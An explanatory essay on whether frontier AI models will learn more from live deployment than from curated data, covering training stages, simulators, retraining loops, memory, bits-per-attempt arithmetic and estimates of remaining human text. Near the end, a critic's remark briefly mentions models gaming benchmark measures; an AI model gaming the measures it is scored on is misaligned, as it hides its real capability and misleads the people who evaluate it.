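# Will frontier AI learn more from live deployment than from curated data?

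## What learning from deployment means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, currently made by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and the training signal is the information that determines the direction of each adjustment. Developers have so far taken most of that signal from material they selected or built before release, such as web text, worked examples and practice tasks. After release, people reply to a model's answers, fix its code, or give up and close the window, which leaves a record of where the model did well or badly. A system learns from deployment when that record changes how it behaves later.

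Learning from deployment can mean, for example, that a company trains next year's model on this year's chats, or that an assistant keeps a notes file about one customer. These are so different that evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

### From raw text to release

A model's training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, and each error slightly changes its weights. The big companies publish few figures about this, so the clearest example is an open model some way below the frontier. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining. Next come 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material richer in mathematics, code and reasoning, and then up to 100 billion more to train the model on long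 inputs.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The model first imitates examples of good answers. It then trains on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model acts, a grader gives the attempt a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

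Developers then test the trained model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results from the final checkpoint unless it states otherwise. OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation on GPT-6 Astra to check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and the results could have blocked even internal use. The weights don't change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, points out that praising a model in a chat doesn't alter them. The knowledge in the weights also has a cutoff date, which is June 2026 for Fable 5.1. The model can look up later events with a search tool, but it has to look them up again the next time it needs them.

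### Where the signal comes from

Curated data is the text, examples, ratings and practice tasks that a developer selects or builds before training. Deployment data is the record of a released model's work with real users, including their replies, edits and outcomes. Simulated environments fall between the two, though people often confuse them with deployment. They are artificial settings where a model practises and is scored without real users.

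Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give examples of these settings. In one, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository with a failing test, and the grader runs the tests. In another, it has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates on a copy of the Airbnb website. The model attempts the same task many times, and training reinforces whatever the better attempts had in common. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to build.

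Software can also produce the tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the company behind the AI code editor Cursor, describes one method in which an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model in training has to rebuild it. The codebase's tests determine the reward.

A model that practises this way does learn from experience. It makes its own attempts and the results change its weights, whereas in pretraining it only predicts what somebody else wrote. But no real user wanted that feature back. The developer chose the task and decided what counts as success, and no customer changed their mind halfway through or accepted the code and rewrote it the next day. Writing as developers, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that a model playing the user introduces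 errors of its own. Simulators are starting to reproduce some of what users do. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes environments that join a copy of the chat program Slack to a browser and a code editor, so that a message can arrive mid-task asking for a different feature, though somebody still has to script the message. The prediction that models will learn mostly from experience could therefore come true even if all of that experience came from simulators and none from deployment.

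Some training tasks are hard to classify as either deployment data or curated data. Barber and Denain note that companies like Cursor can use their user data to build practice tasks. Suppose a company takes a session that went badly, copies the code as it stood, writes a test and trains on the result. The task combines a user's problem with a reward supplied by the developer. The training setup doesn't settle how to classify it, because the same setup can take its tasks from a stored dataset or from a live stream of product requests, as a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025) explains. Anyone who counts deployment data therefore has to state whether they include such tasks.

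### Four routes from use to change

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a chart. The assistant calls a function that the charting library removed shortly after the model's training data ended, and the code crashes. The programmer types in the name of the replacement function, and the assistant fixes the code. If nothing else happens, the correction is lost when the session ends, and the same crash happens again the next morning. The correction might outlast the session in four ways.

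Release-cycle retraining is the slowest route. The company stores and filters many conversations, then trains a later release on what remains. This changes the shared weights, so everyone who moves to the new release benefits, weeks or months after the conversations took place. Companies already do this routinely. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers chats and coding sessions that users report through feedback buttons or otherwise allow the company to use. Since 25 September 2025, users have allowed this for Claude.ai chats unless they turn a setting off, whereas they previously had to turn it on, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to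 opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic may also train on conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. The delay can be fairly short. OpenAI collected its latest data for GPT-6 Astra by 6 August 2026 and released the model in the EU on 3 September, although nothing shows that the latest data included user conversations.

It would be hard to prove that the new model learned anything from the programmer's correction, because by then the company's web crawler has probably also picked up the library's new documentation, which is a better source to learn from.

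In a rapid retraining loop the company updates the deployed model's shared weights from recent use every few hours or days. Cursor does this with its Composer model, as often as every five hours. Software turns each exchange into a reward, so the crash and the annoyed reply count against the attempt that caused them. One programmer's complaint barely registers, but if hundreds of people hit the same crash, the old function becomes less likely in everyone's code within days. A bare reward does not contain the fix, however. It only ranks things the model already does, so the new function catches on only if the model sometimes tries it and users are content with the result. (A developer could also train on the text of the correction, which does contain the fix.)

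Speed matters because fresh records show the current model's mistakes, while month-old records partly show those of an earlier version. Data is on-policy when the version of the model being trained produced it. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal from live use is noisy even when it is on-policy, and that stale data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

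With per-session weight updates, an automatic training step would change some weights during the programmer's session or just after it, making the model more likely to use the new function. A separate copy of a whole frontier model for each user would be far too expensive, so the obvious place for the change is a small set of add-on weights. Transformer compares the storage that one such add-on needs to a short phone video. The update could take effect within seconds or minutes, for that user alone, and the system would store it as changed numbers that nobody can read as a sentence about charts. Titans, a research design from Google, has a similar small memory module that changes its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen. The long-standing worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new material.

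The last route is memory with frozen weights. The assistant saves a plain-text note to a file or database, for instance that this project uses the new charting function, and reads it at the start of the next session. The note is useful immediately to everyone who shares the file, whether that is one person or a whole team. Claude's memory of its users works in a similar way, storing information from chats separately from the model. The programmer can open such a file and correct or delete it. If the assistant fails to retrieve the note, it goes back to using the old function, because the model itself has not changed.

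People use "continual learning" for both of the last two arrangements and for some versions of the rapid loop. The term means lasting improvement from new experience after release, without losing earlier abilities. It applies whether the weights change or only the notes do, so anyone making a claim about continual learning has to specify which they mean.

### How to measure "more"

If a company trained on a great deal of live use, whether it learned *more* from that than from curated data would depend on the unit of measurement, and different units can give very different answers. The reinforcement learning (RL) stage of Olmo 3 is an example. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how much computing each stage of Olmo 3's training used. The RL stage of the largest reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which is 0.3% of the roughly 6.1 trillion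 tokens in the earlier text stages.

Computing cost gives a different answer, for a reason that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) sets out in a formula. Let $N$ be the number of weights. Training on one token takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations, and generating one takes about $2N$. In RL the model has to write the text before it can train on it, so each RL token costs $8N$:

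$$C \approx 6N\,T_{\text{text}} + 8N\,T_{\text{RL}}$$

With Olmo's token counts, this calculation puts RL at about 0.4% of the arithmetic, hardly more than before. But the final post-training stages, RL plus a much smaller round of comparisons, took 96,561 of about 1.22 million processor-hours, or 8%. Chips are far less efficient at writing text one token at a time than at reading it in bulk, and Morrison and colleagues found that the processors doing the weight updates were idle about three-quarters of the time while they waited for text. Counting experiments would raise RL's share further, since trial runs made up over 90% of all processor time spent on RL, compared with 68.5% for pretraining.

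Across Olmo's two model sizes, RL added 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 on tests of complex reasoning, over the scores reached after the comparison stage. Token counts can make RL look negligible and test scores can make it look decisive, though both are accurate.

None of that RL involved live users, and figures for other models need the same caution. The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own post-training and RL. But Cursor also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so the 85% doesn't measure how much the model learned from users.

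The share of performance gained from each source is the measure closest to what people ordinarily mean by "learning more", but it is also the hardest to establish. The clean method is to train the model twice on the same computing budget, once with deployment data and once with more curated data in its place, and compare the results. Even then, the contributions do not add up to 100%, because some data helps only in combination with other data. A correction about a charting library, for example, helps only a model that can already program.

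The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must state whether they trained the model on data from users' interactions with it, whether they used data from the company's other products, and whether training continues after the stated cut-off date. They do not have to publish the share of training data that came from each source. Developers report text volume in one of three bands, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 all fall in the top one, above 10 trillion tokens. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard complains that the bands group very different models together. An outside assessment, AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, faults Anthropic for not listing the services from which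 it collects user data.

Even the yes-or-no answers need interpretation. OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with GPT-6 Astra and "Yes" for its other products. Anthropic ticked "Yes" for both, and added that it may use data from employees' work with internal-only versions. The most likely explanation for OpenAI's "No" is that a model has no public users before its release. The form also makes the distinction between notes and weights a legal one. Material that a model only reads while in operation is exempt from the mandatory sections, unless the model "actively learns" from it.

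Setting a date of 31 December 2028 and focusing on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google turns the question into four claims that can each prove true or false.

1. Release-cycle retraining: at least one of the three publishes figures in which deployment data outweighs curated data in the training that follows pretraining, by compute or by performance gained. The weaker claim, that companies use such data at all, is already true.
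2. Rapid retraining loops: at least one of them confirms that it updates the shared weights of its main general-purpose model from recent use every week or faster. A specialised coding model does not count.
3. Per-session weight updates: at least one of them sells a general-purpose assistant whose weights, add-on weights included, change automatically during or just after an ordinary user's session. Training that a business customer deliberately orders does not count.
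4. Memory with frozen weights: an independent test finds that an assistant from one of the three, carrying notes from at least a month of real work, completes more tasks than the same checkpoint with its memory empty. That a product has a memory feature is not enough.

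## Arguments for and against a shift to live experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known prediction that AI will come to learn mainly from experience. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and Silver, his former student, led Google DeepMind's work on it.

Silver and Sutton argue that a model that imitates people can become competent at almost anything people write about, but can't get far past what people already know. In mathematics, coding and science, the good human data is running out (how fast is disputed). Companies can produce more data, but any fixed method of producing it stops helping once the model is good enough. The data therefore has to get harder as the model improves, which happens automatically when the model learns from its own attempts and their results. Silver and Sutton conclude that experience will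 "ultimately dwarf" the human data in today's systems.

Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience does not depend on live deployment. They define experience as data from an agent interacting with its environment, which can be a piece of software. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then, without being deployed to users, generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a program that checks proofs.

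### Which parts of the argument need real users

Silver and Sutton go on to describe four features of the agents they expect, and here deployment does start to matter, though unevenly.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents to work in long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices might follow sleep and diet for many months and adjust its advice. Months of one person's life are hard to simulate, so this kind of agent needs real users, but its weights don't have to change. A footnote allows the agent to adapt "by any means", including through the text it reads, so an assistant with frozen weights and a good notes file would qualify.

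The agents will also act more directly on the world, by running code, using a computer as a person does, or controlling a telescope or robotic arm. Models can already practise many of the digital actions in simulators built from copied websites and code repositories.

The strongest argument for deployment concerns rewards. At present, an expert typically judges a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the model can't learn to give advice that is better than the expert can recognise. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results, or whether someone enjoyed a cake. No simulator can determine whether a particular person enjoyed a cake, but some grounded rewards don't require a user. A proof checker supplies one, and Silver and Sutton's own examples include the strength of a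 new material as measured in a simulator.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines several according to the user's goal, such as "improve my fitness". Feedback on the user's satisfaction would gradually correct the network, so that a little human judgement could steer learning from many measurements.

The last feature is planning based on experience. The agent would learn to predict the consequences of its actions, such as how a user's sleep will change after a recommendation to join a gym, and would correct its predictions when they are wrong. The argument is that a model that had learned only from human thought of 1,000 years ago might explain physics in theistic terms, and only experiments could correct it. This is a good reason to test ideas against reality, but a company can run experiments in its own laboratory before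 it releases anything.

The remaining arguments for deployment are that it provides a long stream of experience and rewards that depend on a person. Silver and Sutton add that a fixed system becomes badly adapted when the world changes, as in a pandemic. They also concede that real experience is slow to gather, since a drug trial, for example, can't be finished overnight.

### The objection to synthetic data

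Sutton took a harder line in 2026, when he and Khurram Javed, another former student, called synthetic data "a big mistake" in an interview for a venture capital firm's podcast, Training Data's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They have a stake in the answer, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. They base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. Any model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and an agent has to keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it is in.

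Javed objects that synthetic data takes expert labour, because somebody has to decide which data is good. Using it to train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, requires experts who know what the data should look like, whereas a drone that learns from its own flights doesn't need them. Sutton objects that synthetic data is inaccurate, because the program that generates it describes a world smaller than the real one, without the wear in a robot's motors or the thoughts of the person the agent is talking to.

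The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adapt the system to real roads, apparently with success. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and repeatedly find and fix the places where it departed from reality. He would still use simulators, but wants agents to build their own and correct them from experience.

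The labour objection has weakened, because AI now does some of the engineers' work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If models can write and repair practice environments, fewer experts have to. Sutton's objection holds up better. Even if simulators of human customers become cheap to build, someone or something has to compare them with actual customers, which takes deployment data. But a company could make that comparison once per release and train entirely in the corrected simulator. Sutton and Javed have shown that simulators need real data, but not that models must learn live.

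### Workers who learn on the job

Patel's argument for live learning is economic. Patel first made it in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, after spending about a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for editing the show. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a fuller version and describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this answer misses why the biologist is worth employing. She does a hundred small tasks like this a day and learns them from a few remarks, so nobody has to build a training pipeline for the way her laboratory prepares slides and then another for the next task.

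Companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this practice is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

The contrast between live deployment and curated data is probably overstated. Patel accepts that, for common tools, teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. That leaves knowledge specific to one company or person, which no general training run contains. A reader's comment under the essay suggests that even if models need 1,000 times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could report which skills they lack, and other copies could then build the practice environments. Deployment would then mostly determine what to simulate. The commenter also noted that some skills can't be acquired this way, because nobody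 can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to the on-the-job argument by saying that the gap between people and models is a matter of degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjust, much as RL does. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training has pushed them to satisfy their own judgement, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt thought that companies could already update weights throughout deployment, but that doing so was logistically inconvenient and brought only a modest benefit. Another commenter agreed that the difference was a matter of degree, but asked for the best evidence that RL was learning more from each example.

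Models still struggled to check their own work in September 2026. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said that one reason progress might stall is that models "can't check themselves well enough." Live use partly helps with this weakness because the user does the checking, but it doesn't make the model learn more from each check.

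Patel has since raised the possibility that the weights needn't change at all. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel points out that new employees often take six months to become useful, and asks what would happen if a model could hold six months of work in its context window, the text it can read at once. A sponsor's message accompanying the September debate describes a small example, an agent that Patel's team uses to suggest video edits based on a file of Patel's preferences. The file evidently has limits, since two months later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

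### Simulators and frequent releases

RL compares many attempts at the same task. A simulator can reset a code repository and start again hundreds of times, but a programmer whose chart has crashed presents the problem once. An agent practising on a copy of a company's database can also delete it without harming anyone. If a model succeeds at a coding task once in 100 tries, each success in a simulator takes about 100 runs. With real users, 99 people would get broken code for every one who got working code, and they would leave long before the model improved. Live learning therefore suits tasks that the model already does fairly well.

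User feedback is also noisy, as Cursor's engineers found with Composer. Someone who closes the window may be satisfied, annoyed or needed elsewhere. Much of the most important feedback also comes late. A crash shows up within seconds, but the results of a marketing plan take months, and by then the model's developer may have replaced it.

Delayed feedback is a technical problem as well as a nuisance. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, explains why in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Older RL systems that played Atari games learned well from recordings of earlier play, but RL on language models is far less stable. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that produces the attempts and the software that trains on them can make training collapse. Millidge speculates that this happens because pretraining has already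 tuned the weights very finely, so an update in a slightly wrong direction does damage. If he is right, a verdict that arrives three months after the attempt is poorly suited to direct use in RL, although a developer can still use it to write a new practice task.

Another objection is that companies replace their models so often that live updates aren't worth the trouble. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in February 2026 that if you train your own lessons into a model's weights, every few months you must either start again or stay one model behind. He expected notes and written skills to be good enough. Samuel Hammond, who writes on AI policy, similarly argued that live weight updates add little while smarter base models keep arriving, and that skipping the updates avoids awkward questions about privacy.

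This is a strong argument against per-session weight updates, because small add-on weights fit only one base model and a company must retrain or convert them for the next, whereas any model can read a notes file. It is a much weaker argument against retraining at each release, because the company can reuse its stored conversations on each new model. Learning from deployment may even arrive through frequent releases. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, from 2025, predicted steady improvements that would feel like continual learning without being the same thing. According to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the September debate, the participants expected the gap between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. At that pace, a new release and a live update would differ mostly in name. But Charlie O'Neill, who runs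 model training at Baseten, warned in the same debate that hundreds of small updates in a row can erase older abilities.

### Bits per attempt

A more mathematical argument is that a model can learn little from being told only whether it passed or failed. The argument applies to both simulators and live use, but it makes one kind of live feedback look much more valuable than the rest.

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the average information in one verdict is

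$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p=0.5$ this comes to exactly 1 bit, which is the maximum. Now suppose the model succeeds once in 100 attempts. A success would be a surprise worth 6.64 bits, but it happens only 1% of the time. A failure happens 99% of the time and is worth only 0.0145 bits, because everyone expected it:

$$H(0.01) = 0.01\times 6.64 + 0.99\times 0.0145 \approx 0.081$$

A 2025 post by Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website compares learning from pass/fail verdicts with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of 1% of answering correctly, a verdict yields an average of 0.081 bits, while seeing the right answer yields $-\log_2 p$, or 6.64 bits, about 80 times as much. The formula for verdicts treats success and failure symmetrically, so a product that works 99% of the time also yields only 0.081 bits per verdict.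 This is a problem for live learning, because once a product works most of the time, further improvement makes each verdict less informative on average.

RL provides less information per token than pretraining, and the gap grows as attempts get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course, while an RL attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit in total, or 0.0001 bits per token. On long tasks, where an attempt can run to a million tokens, he estimates that RL provides around a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

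Yet RL works extremely well. Millidge, who at first found Ord's reasoning convincing, notes that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten training steps. The proposed explanation is that RL's few bits all concern what the developer wants, whereas pretraining also rewards a model for guessing the exact wording of blog comments, most of which is noise for a task like fixing code. One piece of evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it gives a signal on every token. Ord had allowed for something similar, and suggested that the shortage of bits would lead models to improve at what they practise and little else. Millidge agrees that RL can only move a model a short way from its pretrained state.

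A written correction can provide far more information than a pass/fail verdict. Suppose the programmer's assistant would produce the name of the new charting function once in 1,000 tries. A pass/fail verdict on one attempt then provides 0.011 bits on average. Typing the name for the assistant provides $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, which is nearly 900 times as much. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less.

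Several groups have found ways to use such text to update a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model makes an attempt and receives some text about it, such as an error message. The same model then rereads its attempt alongside that text and assigns new probabilities to each token, lower where the mistake was. Training moves the original model, which doesn't see the text, towards those probabilities. This provides a training signal for every token instead of one number for the whole attempt. On hard problems, the method found solutions as reliably as repeated sampling did, with a third of the attempts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second answer after a critique, then trains it to give that better answer on the first try, without the critique.

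Learning from rich feedback requires that the model do the task better with the feedback than without it, which *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states as a formal assumption. Error messages nearly always meet this condition, but user complaints may not, because users are sometimes wrong. Simulators can also produce error messages in any quantity, so rich feedback doesn't have to come from live deployment. Real users are needed for corrections that no program could generate, such as that a particular client hates pie charts.

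### What the 2026 results in mathematics imply

AI has come far in mathematics, where answers can be checked without asking users. Patel recalls in a November essay that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. These results don't show how the companies trained the models, so user data may have helped. But they make it very hard to argue that superhuman work in general requires live experience.

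Ord objects, in a passage Patel quotes, that there is little evidence AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both are right, but only Ord's point bears on deployment, because the value of a question depends partly on what mathematicians do with it over the following decades, while a proof can be judged on its own.

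Coding lies between the two. Tests can establish whether a program works today. In a post on bits per attempt, Patel asks how models that are world-class at coding competitions can leave foreseeable bugs and clumsy structure throughout a codebase. A plausible answer is that clumsy structure makes the code harder to change a year later, and no test measured that. Records of real use capture some of this difficulty in the edits people make afterwards. Medicine poses a different problem because the trials that can establish whether a drug works each take years, and chat logs can't replace them.

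Live users aren't needed for everything a machine can't check. By Zhang's account, Schulman said in the September debate that post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Paid raters can make many of those judgements before release, since they can recognise a clear explanation or a rude reply as well as a customer can. They can't know what a particular customer will want on a given day, or whether last month's advice worked out. Individual wants are mostly better handled with notes about the customer, because it would be odd to change everyone's model for one person's taste. Training on live experience has the most to offer in learning whether advice worked, but that feedback is also the slowest.

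Learning from live deployment may bring diminishing returns as more copies of a model are deployed. Patel expects the first 1,000 copies of an AI consultant to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

Patel argues that AI research is itself a checkable field, because researchers can measure progress by, for instance, how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is choosing a measure that models can't game. If Patel is right, companies could develop much better learners using only benchmarks and simulators, and a model could already be good at learning from real work when it is first deployed.

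## Estimates of how much curated data remains

Silver and Sutton's prediction rests partly on the belief that good human data is running out. The most commonly cited estimate of how much remains comes from *Will we run out of data?*, a summary by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) that Epoch AI published in June 2024. They estimate the useful stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and forecast with 80% confidence that a single training run will use that much text between 2026 and 2032. The summary accompanies a longer paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) later rewrote.

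### Counting the web

Nobody can count the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, checked how many results Google reported for each, and worked back to the number of pages. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was in fact their central estimate, though the range ran from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

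$$\frac{250\times 10^{9}\times 7000}{4}\approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

When they let each of these figures vary over its plausible range in a simulation, the median came out at 510 trillion.

Most of that text isn't worth training on. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model did best after researchers had thrown away 90% of a raw crawl. Other filters remove much less, and they settled on a usable share of 10% to 40%. On the other hand, a model can read the same text several times and keep learning from it. Earlier research suggested that repetition could be worth 3 to 15 times as much data, and they capped this at 5, because the higher figures would take a wasteful number of passes. With values near the middle of both ranges, the calculation is

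$$510\times 0.2\times 3.9\approx 400\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

The paper gives 400 trillion for the year when developers would reach the limit, while the summary gives 300 trillion. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

Filtering for quality lowers the estimate, and counting repeated training on the same text raises it by nearly as much, so the 300 trillion total is easy to mistake for the number of different tokens of good public text. Dividing by the 3 to 5 repetitions puts that number at 60 to 100 trillion.

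In 2022, Epoch expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They also found that some repetition does little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. Those two findings moved the projected date by four years, to 2028, so the new date should also be treated with some caution.

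### Working out the date

Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models and found that training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year. The largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the time needed to reach 300 trillion is

$$t=\frac{\log(300/10)}{\log 2.4}\approx 3.9\ \text{years}$$

Counted from mid-2024, this puts the date in spring 2028, and the paper's median is also 2028. Because datasets grow exponentially, even large errors in the estimated stock change the date little. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until early 2027, and one of 1,000 trillion until late 2029. Slower growth accounts for much of the rest of the range. If datasets grow only 1.9-fold a year, which is the low end of the paper's interval for growth, 1,000 trillion tokens would last until the end of 2031.

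Developers can also bring the date forward by overtraining, which means giving a model more text than would make the best use of the training budget. They do this because a small model trained for longer costs less to run for every user afterwards. At $6N$ operations per token, training on $D$ tokens costs $C=6ND$. If a developer uses $r$ tokens per weight, then $N=D/r$, and the budget $C$ pays for

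$$D=\sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

The usual rule for getting the most from a training budget is $r=20$, where $r$ is the number of tokens of training text per model weight. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means $r=100$, which takes $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as much text for the same computing. If the amount of text used in training grows 2.4-fold a year, the available text runs out about 11 months earlier, in line with the 2027 that Villalobos and colleagues give. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text, so it runs out 2.6 years earlier, in 2025. Meta overtrained its Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights by a factor of 10.

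### The evidence since 2024

Datasets have kept growing. In *L11*, a lecture at Berkeley in February 2026, the Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) charts the disclosed training data of 27 models on a scale that ends at 40 trillion tokens. Epoch's trend would have put the largest dataset at about 43 trillion by then, so the forecast was roughly right for models whose developers publish such figures. Frontier models are harder to check, partly because the EU's top reporting band starts at a size that the largest datasets had already reached in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the training compute of closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025, and estimates that this compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year. If developers kept to 20 tokens per weight, their need for text would grow as the square root of compute, or 2- to 2.2-fold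 a year, and would reach 300 trillion tokens between late 2028 and the middle of 2029.

Pretraining has not stopped, although Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that it would end because "we have but one internet". In July 2026, Google's chief executive said that the company had started its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

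Developers without a search engine, however, may already face a shortage. Tramel estimates that Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open datasets, contains about 15 trillion tokens of usable text. This is near the low end of the range implied by Epoch's figures, 13 to 52 trillion, which is 10% to 40% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion raw tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens twice gives 30 trillion, less than the largest disclosed datasets. Google's index is about four times the size of Common Crawl, so the company presumably has more time before it runs short.

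Tramel puts the practical limit on repeating training data at about two passes for mixture-of-experts models, compared with four for the older design. Frontier models now use the mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of a network's many sub-networks process each token. Each sub-network therefore trains on a fraction of the text, and repetition does more damage. If repetition is worth a factor of 2 instead of about 4, Epoch's estimate of the stock halves and the date it runs out comes nine or ten months earlier.

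The same design makes overtraining hard to measure. Tramel's fit to the disclosed models gives 614 training tokens for each weight that is active on a given token, but only 36 for each weight overall. Relative to the rule of 20 tokens per weight, this is thirtyfold overtraining if only active weights count, but less than twofold if all weights do.

Epoch's stock also includes pages that developers may no longer be able to collect. *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing private data, describes publishers who block AI crawlers or try to damage models trained on their work, but gives no figures. Even if blocking removed as much as half the stock, the date would again move by less than a year. Blocking also doesn't affect copies that companies have already downloaded.

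### Making the same text go further

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic text, written by models, reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. That judgement is now out of date. The main worry was model collapse. If each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear and the text becomes increasingly uniform. But developers can mix synthetic text with real text, and experiments that did so avoided the collapse.

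The approach that has worked best for general text is to have a small model rewrite existing web pages. In Tramel's example, the model takes a sentence saying that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power, and states the same facts in different words. In a study of more than 1,000 model variants, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text made training converge 5 to 10 times faster. Purely synthetic text did no better than ordinary web text. In another comparison, a model trained on 23 billion tokens from a rephrased dataset reached the accuracy that otherwise took 180 billion tokens. Rewriting and training together used 14% as much computing as training on the 180 billion tokens.

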